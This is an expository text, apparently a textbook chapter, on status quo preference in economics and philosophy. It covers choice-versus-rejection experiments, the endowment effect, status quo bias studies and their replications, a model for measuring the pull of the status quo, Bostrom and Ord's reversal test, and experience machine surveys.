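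In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported experiments in which people's choices were inconsistent with their rejections. One asked people to imagine serving on a jury in a custody case. Parent A was average in most respects. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also minor health problems and a lot of work-related travel. Asked which parent should get custody, 64 per cent of one group chose Parent B. Asked which parent should be denied custody, 55 per cent of another group also chose Parent B. These figures total 119 per cent, but would total about 100 if people rejected whichever parent they would not choose. Across eight such problems, on subjects including holidays, lotteries and ice cream, the totals for the option with more good and bad features ranged from 110 to 125 per cent. Shafir argued that people look for strengths when they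 choose and for weaknesses when they reject.

Attempts to replicate the finding have had mixed results. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated all eight problems with 1,026 people. Two gave similar results, two gave opposite results and four showed no effect. In the custody problem, the shares of people awarding and denying custody to the same parent added up to 101.8 per cent. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that some descriptions had changed meaning since 1993, and that people now saw "average working hours", for instance, as a clear advantage. Shafir and Cheek rewrote the custody problem using features that people currently rated as good, bad or neutral. This time 71 per cent awarded custody to the parent with more good and bad features, and 57 per cent denied custody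 to the same parent.

Shafir and Cheek accept that simple response errors contribute to such results, for instance when people name the parent they favour after being asked whom to reject. But such errors can't plausibly explain the new custody result, because if 71 per cent of the second group also favoured that parent, about two-thirds of the group would have had to answer the wrong question. The effect seems real for some pairs of options, though the failed replications suggest that it depends heavily on the details. To find out which of two options a person prefers, an observer should ask both which one they would choose and which they would reject, especially if one option has striking good and bad points.

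### Choices that depend on other people

A person's choice can also depend on what other people do. Stafford describes a buyer who would pay $14,000 for a reliable used car and $10,000 for one with hidden faults. She can't tell them apart, so she won't risk $14,000, and owners of reliable cars won't sell for less. She ends up buying a faulty car for $10,000, although she wanted a reliable one and would have paid its owner's price.

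Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for a similar gap in social media, in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked TikTok or Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Each offer a student accepted became the upper bound on her valuation, and each offer she refused became the lower bound, until the range was $20 wide. To encourage honest answers, they told students that a computer would set the actual payment, and that a student would get the deal only if her answers showed she would accept it. Asking for more than she needed could therefore make her miss a deal she wanted, but could not raise the payment.

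The researchers then asked what students would need if all other participating students at their university had also been asked to deactivate for money. Finally, they asked what each student would pay, or need to receive, to have every participating student's account deactivated, including her own. The average answers were:

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivate alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
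| Deactivate when the others are asked to as well | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| Deactivate everyone's account | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

A student who refuses $40 to quit TikTok on her own is comparing two situations in which everyone else still uses it. Her refusal therefore doesn't show that she benefits from TikTok, though an observer would conclude from the first row that students do. If we count a campus without TikTok as zero, she is on average at about −$24 when she and everyone else use it, and about −$79 when only she has left. She is right to stay while the others do, but she would be better off if they all left.

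*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the work, reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying among users who wanted everyone's accounts deactivated. For comparison, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, which people can enjoy even if their friends don't use them. Students valued these apps even when the alternative was for everyone to lose them.

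The dollar amounts may not hold for students in general. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who declined may like the apps more. The number of trapped users is also unclear. About 60 per cent of the TikTok users would have paid for everyone to leave for four weeks, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Both answers could be honest, since a user may want everyone to take a month's break without wanting the app to disappear.

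### What behaviour cannot rule out

Bursztyn and colleagues could estimate the value of a campus without TikTok because they found a way to let students choose it. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, describe a preference that no choice could reveal. They imagine a person who cares about what she gets and also about what else she could have had. Write u(cake | cake, death) for her utility when she gets cake and could have had a painful death instead, and u(cake | cake) for her utility when cake was the only possibility. Suppose that:

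- u(cake | cake, death) > u(death | cake, death)
- u(death | death) > u(cake | cake)

A person might take cake whenever she has a choice, yet be happier if someone imposed a painful death on her than if someone imposed cake. Her choices can't test the claim about imposed outcomes, because she always has an alternative when she makes them. Asking her which outcome she would like imposed doesn't help, because she could still get either one and would therefore ask for cake.

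We have to assume that a person ranks cake and death the same way whether or not she has a choice, because no behaviour could confirm it. Nobody doubts this about cake and death, but the assumption is less safe in ordinary cases. A dieter may take cake whenever a host offers both cake and fruit, and still be happier at a dinner where the host serves only fruit.

Köszegi and Rabin conclude that, since every theory needs some assumption beyond behaviour, economists may as well use reasonable ones that allow for mistakes. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads six times in a row, and a person can bet on the next flip. A correct bet on heads has a 55 per cent chance of winning $1, and a correct bet on tails has a 45 per cent chance. If she bets on tails, and wants the dollar equally however the coin lands, she must think the chance of tails is above 55 per cent. This is the gambler's fallacy, the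 belief that tails is "due".

If someone bets against a streak of coin flips, an economist could insist that she likes betting on a change, but would then learn less from her other choices. Suppose that after six heads she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails she asks for the reverse. If she commits the gambler's fallacy, she thinks the streak will probably end, so she is choosing the better chance of blueberries each time and must like them more. If instead her tastes depend on how the coin lands, the economist can't tell from these choices which berries she prefers.

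## Preferring things as they are

Ana refused both transfers, perhaps because she has a status quo preference, a tendency to keep the current option because it is the current one.

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, takes "because" here to refer to the person's motives. A useful test is whether she would still prefer the option if she learned that it was not the status quo. If Ana would pick the inland city from a list of places she had never lived in, she just likes the city. She can have a status quo preference without being aware of it, and can also have other reasons for staying.

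The status quo depends on how the situation is described. In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done better in blind taste tests, and American customers objected. Nebel points out that a drinker may be more attached to the current brand than to the current taste.

### Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. (This is the economist William Samuelson, not the Paul Samuelson of revealed preference theory.) In one problem, a great-uncle has left you money and you choose among four investments. Some students read that they had inherited cash. Others read that much of the money was already in one of the four, and that moving it would cost next to nothing. Each student saw only one version. These are the shares who chose each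 investment:

| Investment | Money already in it | Inherited as cash | Money already in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Every investment was most popular when the money was already in it. Some of these percentages come from fewer than 20 students, but the other problems gave similar results. Across the six problems with four options, 17 of the 24 options were most popular as the status quo, less popular when there was no status quo, and least popular when another option was the status quo.

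Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the data with a line, S = 0.17 + 0.83N. N is the share of people who choose an option when there is no status quo, and S is the share who choose it when it is the status quo. An option that would get half the choices with no status quo gets about 59 per cent as the status quo. The less popular an option is, the more it gains, so one of four equally popular options goes from 25 to about 38 per cent.

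The students earned nothing for their answers, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real decisions. Harvard employees could change their health plan every year, but only about 3 per cent did. Among employees aged 42 to 51, 43.1 per cent of those who had enrolled before 1980 were in the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 22.7 per cent of recent enrollees. Recent enrollees in the other age groups were also less likely to be in Blue Cross. This is good evidence that people keep the plan they have, but weaker evidence about why. Many of the newer plans limited the choice of doctor, and long-standing members may have had a doctor they wanted to keep. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version that kept the free choice of doctor, 466 members moved to it within a year.

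Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the problems online. In the first round 311 people answered two of them, and a year later 316 people answered all four. The researchers registered their plans in advance and used only the versions with four options. They estimated that the original study had, on average, only a 57 per cent chance of detecting effects of the size it reported.

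Three of the four problems again showed a status quo effect. Xiao and colleagues measured it with odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing an option when it is the status quo with the odds of choosing it when another option is. With an odds ratio of 2.5, an option's share would rise from 20 to about 38 per cent when it became the status quo. In a problem about dividing a road-safety budget, every odds ratio was at least 2.47. The odds ratios ranged from 1.81 to 4.88 for a choice among college jobs and from 1.66 to 3.15 for the investments, though several individual differences in these two problems were not statistically significant.

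The fourth problem, about the colour of a new car, showed little or no effect. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people know which colours they like, and that the status quo was only the colour the dealer had. In the budget problem, by contrast, a reader could assume that somebody had chosen the current division for a good reason. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment could not test them.

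### Six possible causes

Moving is tiring and expensive, so Ana might prefer the coast but not by enough to justify the trouble. Finding and comparing alternatives also takes effort. If effort and expense are the whole explanation, she will stop favouring her current home once the firm arranges and pays for everything and tells her all she needs to know. With any of the other causes, she could still favour it somewhat. Samuelson and Zeckhauser still found a preference for staying when they asked students about moving a firm's office, with the new landlord covering the expenses. On average, students valued the better building's advantage over the other at 10 per cent of the rent when they would have to move into it, and at 22 per cent when they would have to leave it.

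People may also keep what they have because they have no preference between it and the alternative. Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, argues that people need a motive to change anything. Gal asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia that they could swap, with no real effort, for one from the other city. More than 85 per cent kept their coin. Someone influenced only by inertia would keep what she has if the alternative were identical, but would switch for a trivial gain. Ana would ignore an offer to swap her flat for an identical one across the landing, even if someone else carried the furniture, but would accept if the rent there were a dollar lower.

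Loss aversion means giving losses more weight than gains of the same size. Ericson and Fuster (2013), in *The Endowment Effect*, show how it could stop someone who owns a mug from trading it for a pen. Besides the ordinary value of each object, she feels the pen as a gain and the mug as a loss. She trades only if

u_pen + η(u_pen − λu_mug) ≥ u_mug

where η is the weight she puts on gains and losses, and λ is how many times more a loss counts than an equal gain. This rearranges to

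u_pen ≥ u_mug × (1 + ηλ) / (1 + η)

If η is 1 and λ is 2, the pen must be worth 1.5 times as much as the mug. The pull therefore grows in proportion to the value of what she holds. She would give up a $4 mug only for a pen worth $6, and a $40 mug only for one worth $60. None of the other causes implies a fixed proportion. Samuelson and Zeckhauser doubted that loss aversion fully explained status quo effects, because they found them in problems that didn't present anything as a gain or a loss. One of these, the car-colour problem, failed to replicate, but another, the budget problem, replicated well.

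Ana may be unable to rank a city full of her friends against a town by the sea. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) discusses a rule for such people, which is to keep the status quo unless they find something they prefer. In a related model, *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) supposes that a person considers only the options that appeal to her given her status quo, and picks the best of those. A bad enough status quo then doesn't affect her choice. For example, someone who will be homeless unless she accepts one of two jobs just compares the jobs. The model also allows someone to favor the status quo even if she would sell a thing for no more than she would pay to buy it, whereas loss aversion normally makes the selling price higher.

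We can test for incomparability by removing the status quo. Suppose Ana had been choosing between the two offices before she lived in either place. If she had found them exactly equal, an extra $100 a year at the coastal office would have led her to choose it. If she had been unable to compare them, she would still have been undecided. In practice, it is hard to separate incomparability from Gal's account, because Gal also thinks that most preferences are too vague for a small bonus to matter.

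A person may also keep the status quo to avoid a hard decision. Dean (2008), in *Status Quo Bias in Large and Small Choice Sets*, had people choose between lotteries, then made each person's choice the status quo in a second, larger menu. As the second menu grew, people moved away from other lotteries and towards the status quo, even when the added lotteries were clearly inferior. Someone who ranks her options has no reason to do this, however much her ranking favours the status quo, because adding a lottery she would never pick doesn't make a better one any worse. If Ana is avoiding a decision, the firm could make her more likely to stay by adding a third office that nobody would choose. Dean found that models in which people rank their options fitted better in small menus, so the same person's choices may need different explanations at different times.

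Finally, people may value a thing because it already exists. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when we could replace it with something somewhat better, and Nebel defends a similar view. This attachment is to the thing itself, so people can feel it for things they neither own nor chose. Ana might oppose replacing an old theatre with a slightly better one in a town where she has never lived. She wouldn't feel this attachment to a car park if she saw nothing valuable in it.

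### Mugs and chocolate

Knetsch (1989), in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, tested people's preference for keeping what they have, using real goods. He gave 76 students a coffee mug each, had them fill in a short questionnaire, and then offered to swap the mug for a large Swiss chocolate bar. To trade, a student only had to hold up a piece of coloured paper. Another 87 students started with the chocolate and could trade it for a mug, and 55 started with nothing and chose between the two.

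Of the students who started with a mug, 89 per cent kept it. Of those who started with nothing, 56 per cent took a mug, and of those who started with chocolate, 10 per cent swapped it for a mug. If owning an object made no difference, these shares should have been about the same.

Many researchers took this reluctance to trade as evidence of loss aversion, an idea that comes from prospect theory. Plott and Zeiler (2005) disagreed in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*. Students might have thought the experimenter had given them the better object, or felt that it would be rude to hand back a gift. According to Ericson and Fuster, Plott and Zeiler removed such cues by telling people that chance had decided who got which object, no longer stressing ownership, and letting people choose privately on a form. The reluctance to trade then disappeared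 completely or almost completely.

Knetsch and a colleague, Wong, then reproduced that null result, but they found a moderate reluctance to trade when they described the trade as giving something up and changed how they assigned the objects. In another version, they handed people an object but told them they did not own it yet, and the reluctance was very large. Holding an object and thinking of a trade as a loss seem to matter more than formally owning the object.

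Trading experience also affects how strongly people prefer what they already have. The economist John List ran exchange experiments at sports-card shows and found that occasional traders kept what he gave them, while the most experienced traders and dealers did not. This could have been because people who trade easily become dealers, so List recruited 60 people and paid half of them to trade more over six months. In that half, the share who traded in his experiments rose from 10 to over 50 per cent, while in the other half it stayed below a quarter. This is fairly good evidence that practice makes people less inclined to keep what they have, though List accepted that the people he paid might have guessed what he wanted to see.

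Another explanation is that people measure losses against what they expected to have, not what they already own. Someone who thinks she will probably have to give up her mug should then be more willing to trade it. *Randomizing Endowments* (2014) tested this by varying the chance of a forced exchange and reported results that went against the prediction.

### Measuring the pull

An observer can measure a status quo preference without knowing its cause by adding a status quo weight, κ, to the formula for noisy choices:

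P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(u_new − u_old − κ)))

The new option must now be better than the old one by κ before the person is as likely to switch as to stay.

Suppose Ana's firm assigned its staff to the two offices by lot and now offers everyone a transfer to the other one. Of the inland staff, 30 per cent accept. Of the coastal staff, 10 per cent accept. Let d be the utility of the coast minus the utility of the inland city. If p is the share who switch, the formula means that ln(p / (1 − p)) equals θ(u_new − u_old − κ), where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives one equation for each office:

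- Inland staff: θd − θκ = ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.847
- Coastal staff: −θd − θκ = ln(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.197

Adding the equations gives θκ ≈ 1.52, and subtracting them gives θd ≈ 0.675. Since d is positive, the staff prefer the coast. With no status quo, the share choosing the coast would be 1 / (1 + exp(−0.675)), or about 66 per cent. Yet 70 per cent of the inland staff turned it down, and an observer who saw only their answers would probably conclude that they preferred the inland city.

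We can't separate κ from θ here, because doubling θ and halving every utility would produce the same choices. But we can compare κ with d. The pull of the current office is about 2.3 times as strong as the preference for the coast.

The calculation assumes that the two groups have similar tastes. If the staff had chosen their own offices, the coastal office would be full of people who love the sea, and their refusals would reflect that love instead of a preference for the status quo.

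It also assumes that κ is the same in both directions. Suppose θκ is 0.847 for leaving the inland city and 2.197 for leaving the coast. The formula then gives the same 30 and 10 per cent with d equal to zero, so the staff would have no preference for the coast. Loss aversion makes this a real concern, since people would feel a stronger pull towards the place they value more. The firm could find out by asking new recruits, who have no office yet, which office they want.

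Knetsch's third group, which started with no object, allows a similar check. In his other two groups, 11 per cent of students given a mug traded it for chocolate, and 10 per cent of those given chocolate traded it for a mug. These rates imply a θκ of about 2.1 and almost no difference in value between the objects. The formula then predicts that about 49 per cent of the third group would take the mug. Of the 55 students in that group, 56 per cent did, a difference well within the range of chance.

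A single κ may also obscure differences between people. *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes*, an exchange study with 607 people and a preregistered replication with 417, assumes that some people give gains more weight than losses. Such people would have a negative κ and would tend to swap what they have for something no better.

### Whether it is a mistake

An observer who finds that κ is large still has to decide whether to count it as part of what Ana wants. Most economists treat a status quo preference as a bias. In standard theory, a choice should depend only on the features of the options that the person cares about, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser's labels changed none of those. The students' comments support this view. Those who noticed the wording said it shouldn't make much difference, and most were surprised to learn that it did. If people don't endorse the influence of a label,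 we have some reason to call it an error by their own standards.

A status quo preference can also leave people worse off. Two neighbours might each hold the object that the other would like more. If each would gain 1 from a swap and κ is 2 for both, neither will trade, although each would have picked the other object if they had started with neither.

Nebel accepts that some status quo preferences are irrational but argues that others are fully rational. Few would object to someone who keeps what she has because switching is costly, because the alternative is uncertain, or because she doesn't want to rethink her route to work every morning. Critics object when the motive is loss aversion, money already spent, or the bare fact that something is the status quo.

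Nebel first replies to people who think reasons come only from a person's own preferences. These people can call a preference irrational if it would not survive full information and clear thinking. But in many experiments, people already know as much about the alternatives as about the status quo, so more information would not obviously change their minds. A critic could insist that an ideal chooser must not know which option is the status quo. This would remove the preference for the status quo, but it assumes that the status quo is irrelevant, which is the point in dispute.

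A consistent κ doesn't expose a person to the money pump either. If she chooses without noise and her values stay the same, she switches only when the new option is better than her current one by more than κ, so no series of switches can bring her back to an option she has given up.

Other philosophers think that reasons come from the features of the outcomes. Nebel suggests to them that existing things of value deserve some loyalty. On this view, someone who keeps an old theatre is responding to a real reason that would not apply if the theatre were only a proposal.

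This defence works better for theatres than for most of the experiments. It is hard to believe that a mug becomes worth preserving within minutes, or that a budget split does because a questionnaire calls it current. A case from Samuelson and Zeckhauser is less clear. The West German government had to move a small town to mine the coal beneath it, and offered to rebuild the town in a similar valley nearby. Planners suggested scores of layouts, but the townspeople chose one very like the winding streets they already had. Samuelson and Zeckhauser treat this as status quo bias, since the old layout had grown up without a plan and was probably inefficient. Loyalty to existing things can't fully justify the choice, because the old streets were going to be destroyed anyway. But if the residents valued knowing their way around and living next to the same people, their choice was reasonable, because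 a copy of the old town could preserve some of that.

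## When a preference for the status quo is the simplest explanation

An observer who has answers from a whole staff can calculate the status quo weight, κ. With only Ana's two refusals, the case for a status quo preference rests on simplicity instead:

1. At equal pay, Ana turned down a move from the inland city to the coast, and later a move from the coast to the inland city.
2. If she strictly ranked one place above the other and always chose the one she ranked higher, she would have accepted one of these offers.
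3. One ranking and a large enough κ explain both refusals.
4. No other explanation fits her choices as well with so few parts.
5. If several explanations fit equally well, we should prefer the one with the fewest parts.

So Ana probably has a status quo preference.

The parameter κ, which is how much better a new place must be before Ana will move, explains both refusals. If κ is 3 and she makes no careless choices, she will refuse both offers when the sea is better by 2, when it is worse by 2, and when the two places are equally good. Her refusals therefore show only that the difference is no bigger than κ, not which place she likes more. An observer who wants to know more has to rely on her remark about the sea or offer her better terms.

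Fewer parts are preferable because an explanation with many adjustable parts can fit almost any record of choices, including accidental ones, so its fit is weak evidence that it is true. Giving Ana a new ranking each morning could explain everything she does, but it would never let us predict what she would do tomorrow. If κ is fixed, she should turn down small improvements in either direction and accept large ones, a prediction that could turn out false. Some researchers measure simplicity by the length of a computer program instead of the number of parts.

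### Other explanations of Ana's refusals

The claim that no other explanation with so few parts fits as well is the weakest of the five. Ana may find the two places equally good, an explanation that needs no κ. If she breaks ties at random, she had a one in four chance of staying both times, so luck could easily explain her choices. Six refusals in a row would be harder to attribute to luck, since the chance would be one in 64. She may also break ties by doing nothing, as in Gal's account of inertia, but then she would move for a small bonus, unlike someone with a large κ.

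It is also possible that Ana expected to dislike the coast and found that she loved it. This explanation requires her beliefs to have changed between the two offers, but people do learn about places by living in them. The firm could test it by moving her inland again and then offering her the coast. She will accept if she has discovered that the coast is better, and refuse for a third time if she just prefers to stay where she is.

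A change in her tastes is harder to detect. If Ana grows fond of wherever she lives, she will refuse every offer, just as she would with a large κ. The firm could separate the two explanations by offering her the return move on her first day at the coast. Fondness for a town usually takes months to develop, whereas Knetsch's students were reluctant to trade their mugs after a short questionnaire.

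Two refusals aren't enough to rule out any of these possibilities. A preference for the status quo is a reasonable first guess, but we would learn more from making one more well-chosen offer than from arguing about which explanation is simplest.

### Why one refusal is not enough

If Ana had refused only the transfer to the coast, a ranking with the inland city on top would fully explain her choice. Adding κ would complicate the explanation without improving its fit. The same is true of someone who has kept the same bank for twenty years. She may dislike change, or she may think it's the best bank.

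Ana also said that she would rather live by the sea. If we count this remark as evidence, her first refusal already conflicts with it, and a preference for the status quo, κ, could explain the conflict. But it could be explained just as well if she was being polite, or was talking only about the scenery. Each explanation adds one part to a simple ranking, so we can't choose between them by counting parts. Her second refusal helps because politeness about the sea doesn't explain why she turned down the inland city.

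### Counting preferences and mistakes

In a longer record, some choices will be slips. An observer who insists on explaining every choice will invent preferences to account for them, while an observer who allows only one ranking will dismiss real preferences as errors. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, proposed a compromise between these extremes. The observer picks the number of rankings, k, that minimises

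k + λε_k

where ε_k is the smallest number of choices that k rankings leave unexplained, and λ is the penalty for each of them. In effect, every extra ranking has a price. It has to explain at least 1/λ choices that the observer would otherwise call mistakes.

Liang applies this to the milk purchases of 500 Danish households, which the economists Crawford and Pendakur had already analysed. Each household counts as one choice:

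| Number of rankings | Households left unexplained | Households explained by the last ranking added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 321 |
| 2 | 79 | 100 |
| 3 | 26 | 53 |
| 4 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 |

Five rankings account for every household, but the fifth accounts for only eight. Liang keeps a ranking only if it explains at least qn choices, where n is the number of choices in the record and q is a slight overestimate of how often people make mistakes. If q is 2 per cent, a ranking must explain at least ten households, so the fifth is dropped and the observer should treat those eight purchases as errors. If q is 15 per cent, the threshold rises to 75 households and only two rankings meet it.

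This price works because a long record will almost certainly contain fewer than qn mistakes, so a ranking that fits nothing but mistakes can't cover its cost. A real preference can cover it if it leads to different choices from the others often enough. Liang proves that the method finds the true number of preferences, K, with a probability that approaches 1 as the record grows, provided that

δ > q / (1 − q)^K

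Here δ measures how often the preferences visibly disagree. To calculate it, we imagine the record without mistakes, count the separate groups of K choices that each need K rankings to explain, and divide by the length of the record. The condition becomes hard to meet when people have many preferences or make many mistakes. With more than five preferences, it can't hold once q reaches 10 per cent.

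Suppose Ana's firm moves her back and forth and makes her 20 offers, ten in each place, and she refuses them all. A single ranking leaves ten refusals unexplained, and a second ranking explains all ten. If we think she makes mistakes less than 10 per cent of the time, the second ranking has to explain only two choices to justify adding it. It explains far more than that, so carelessness is not a plausible explanation for her behaviour. With only her original two refusals, the threshold would be a fifth of a choice, and the method would add a ranking to explain a single mistake. Liang's result gives no guarantee for such short records.

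For Ana, the method gives two opposite rankings but doesn't show when she uses each one, because Liang assumes that the observer can't see which frame a person is in. Someone who knows where Ana was living at each offer will notice that she always ranks her current home first. With two places, describing this as two rankings is about as simple as describing it as one ranking and κ. With ten cities, we would need ten rankings, each with a different city on top, unless we used one ranking and κ. The case for κ as the simpler explanation is therefore much stronger when a person has refused to leave many places.

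Counting rankings also has a flaw, because any ranking combined with its exact reverse permits every possible choice between two options. The pair therefore fits any such choices without predicting them. To address the general problem, Liang suggests penalising the number of different choices that a set of rankings allows when the aim is to learn what a person's preferences imply. Even then, the observer may not learn the rankings themselves, because Liang shows that choices alone cannot identify any set of three or more rankings, even if the person never makes a mistake.

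### The reversal test

Philosophers have looked for bias in moral arguments by checking whether people reject changes in both directions. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) consider a medically safe treatment that would make people more intelligent. Many people think it would do more harm than good. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether it would be good to safely lower everyone's intelligence. Most would say no, which commits them to the view that our present level of intelligence is better than one slightly higher or lower.

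If a quantity can take a wide range of values, few of them will be better than all their neighbours, so it would be a coincidence if the current value were one of those few. Someone who opposes both increasing and decreasing it should therefore explain why. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord say, we have reason to suspect status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for the status quo. Nebel restates this test so that it applies to preferences as well as to judgements about what is good, and describes it as fallible evidence of irrationality rather than a definition.

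Ana's working hours can be raised or lowered, unlike her choice between two offices. Suppose she works 37 hours a week and refuses both 36 and 38 at the same hourly pay. If the firm set the same hours for everyone, it would be surprising if 37 suited her exactly, so her refusals suggest a preference for the status quo. They are weaker evidence if she picked the hours herself, because she probably picked hours that suited her. The test is convincing only when nothing has already moved the quantity towards its best value.

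Bostrom and Ord discuss how natural selection might have brought a trait close to its best level. It has probably kept the human heart close to the ideal size for the body, so someone who opposes both larger and smaller hearts has a good answer to the reversal test. Bostrom and Ord think this answer fails for intelligence, because modern life demands more abstract reasoning than life on the savanna did, the extra energy a larger brain needs is now easy to get, and natural selection favours reproduction rather than happiness.

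Bostrom and Ord consider three more answers. Changing may be more trouble than it is worth, as it might be if the United States adopted the metric system. The possible losses from a change may outweigh the possible gains. Or a person may hold that we should benefit only people who exist now or will exist whatever we do, so we have no reason to create more intelligent people. Bostrom and Ord argue that none of these answers justifies opposing greater intelligence. They accept that such answers sometimes succeed, as in the case of making everyone four inches taller, which would require new clothes and buildings for no obvious benefit.

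Someone who opposes a change but would welcome its opposite easily passes the reversal test. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement partly because it would give parents more control over their children's traits. He seems to think that parents already have too much influence, so his objection doesn't assume that the current level is ideal. The US President's Council on Bioethics, by contrast, worried about longer human lives but said it would not favour shorter ones. Bostrom and Ord think the council should have given an argument for the current lifespan.

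Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked another way to answer the challenge, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. Bostrom and Ord themselves accept that the test is weaker for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain the best one. If Ana refused both a 10-hour week and a 60-hour week, we would learn almost nothing about her attitude to change.

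### The double reversal test

A person who rejects both changes might still object to the disruption and risk of changing anything. Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is meant to take these into account. In their example, a poison has entered the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Scientists have a treatment that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Most of us would want people to take it. Years later the poison starts to clear, so intelligence will rise above its original level unless somebody intervenes. It seems absurd to put poison back in the water to prevent this.

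Once the poison is gone, the result is the same as if people had taken the treatment without ever being poisoned. Bostrom and Ord conclude that anyone who would take the treatment, and would not restore the poison, has a strong reason to think the treatment would be good even for people who were never poisoned.

The story separates two meanings of "status quo" that coincide in Ana's case, namely the current level of something and whatever happens if nobody acts. A person's answers to the two questions can therefore suggest which of them matters to her:

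| Take the treatment when the poison arrives? | Restore the poison when it clears? | What would explain both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | She wants people to be more intelligent |
| Yes | Yes | She wants to keep the current level |
| No | No | She is reluctant to intervene |
| No | Yes | She wants people to be less intelligent |

One objection is that people may care how an outcome comes about. Someone might think it right to repair damage but wrong to improve on a healthy brain, and so refuse the treatment when there is no poison. Bostrom and Ord set such views aside because they ask only whether the consequences would be good. An observer trying to infer a person's preferences can't do so, because these views may be part of what she prefers. Another objection is that people who had taken the treatment for years would be used to it, and so would find the rise in intelligence less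 disturbing. Bostrom and Ord reply, reasonably, that this difference is too small to settle the matter.

### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that could give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would not know that the experiences were unreal. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, and inferred that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

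Most people prefer reality to a more pleasant illusion, and many philosophers have treated this as a decisive objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a person's life go better or worse for her. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation, which is that people have this preference because contact with reality is valuable in itself.

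In surveys, most people refuse to enter the experience machine. Weijers (2013) reports in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* that 66 of 79 students (84 per cent) preferred to stay in reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hindriks and Douven found that 71 per cent did so with a shorter version of the story. When they replaced the machine with a pill, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. But a pill can leave a person's view of the world intact, so this may be a different choice.

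Some people refuse because they misunderstand the offer or don't accept its terms. About a third of the students who refused in Weijers's survey gave reasons that ignored the terms of the story, such as a worry that the machine might break down. If someone refuses because she doubts the machine, we learn little about whether she values reality, just as we learned little from Nadia's refusal about how much she valued her ticket if she doubted the buyer.

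Even if everyone accepted the terms, these surveys record refusals in one direction only. Everybody who answered believed they were already living in reality, so they might have refused because they value reality or because they prefer the life they have. In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed asking the opposite question, whether you would leave the machine if you were already in it. Felipe De Brigard put versions of this question to students in a study published in 2010, with about 24 students answering each. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results:

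| What the students read about their real life | Share who would leave the machine |
|---|---|
| No description | 54% |
| They are a prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people valued reality as much as Nozick's argument suggests, we might expect more of them to leave a simulation for real life, especially a life of wealth. De Brigard concluded that they were attached to the life they had known, whether or not it was real.

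We can combine the two kinds of question to see how large this attachment might be. Suppose the same people had answered both, with 84 per cent refusing to enter the machine and 54 per cent choosing to leave it for an undescribed reality. Suppose also that nobody would switch in both cases. Then the 54 per cent who would leave the machine would also refuse to enter it, so they choose reality wherever they start. Another 30 per cent would neither enter nor leave, so they choose the status quo. The remaining 16 per cent choose the machine either way.

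These figures are only an illustration. If 10 per cent of people would switch in both cases, perhaps because they like novelty, the same survey results would mean that 44 per cent choose reality, 40 per cent the status quo and 6 per cent the machine. The samples are also very small. With 24 students, a result of 54 per cent is compatible with a true figure of about 35 to 72 per cent, so even if nobody would switch in both cases, the status quo group could be anywhere from 12 to 49 per cent.

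The two surveys also questioned different students, and Weijers says it is impossible to know how much of the gap this explains. The two choices were not exact opposites either, because Nozick's machine offers a life much more enjoyable than your present one, while De Brigard's students had to compare their present life with a reality they knew nothing about. Ana's two offers were better evidence because they involved the same two places.

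### Removing the status quo from the story

Weijers tried to avoid these problems by describing a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Boris had nearly all his best experiences in the machine and must now choose one life for good. About 55 per cent of respondents thought he should choose the machine, compared with 16 per cent who would enter Nozick's machine.

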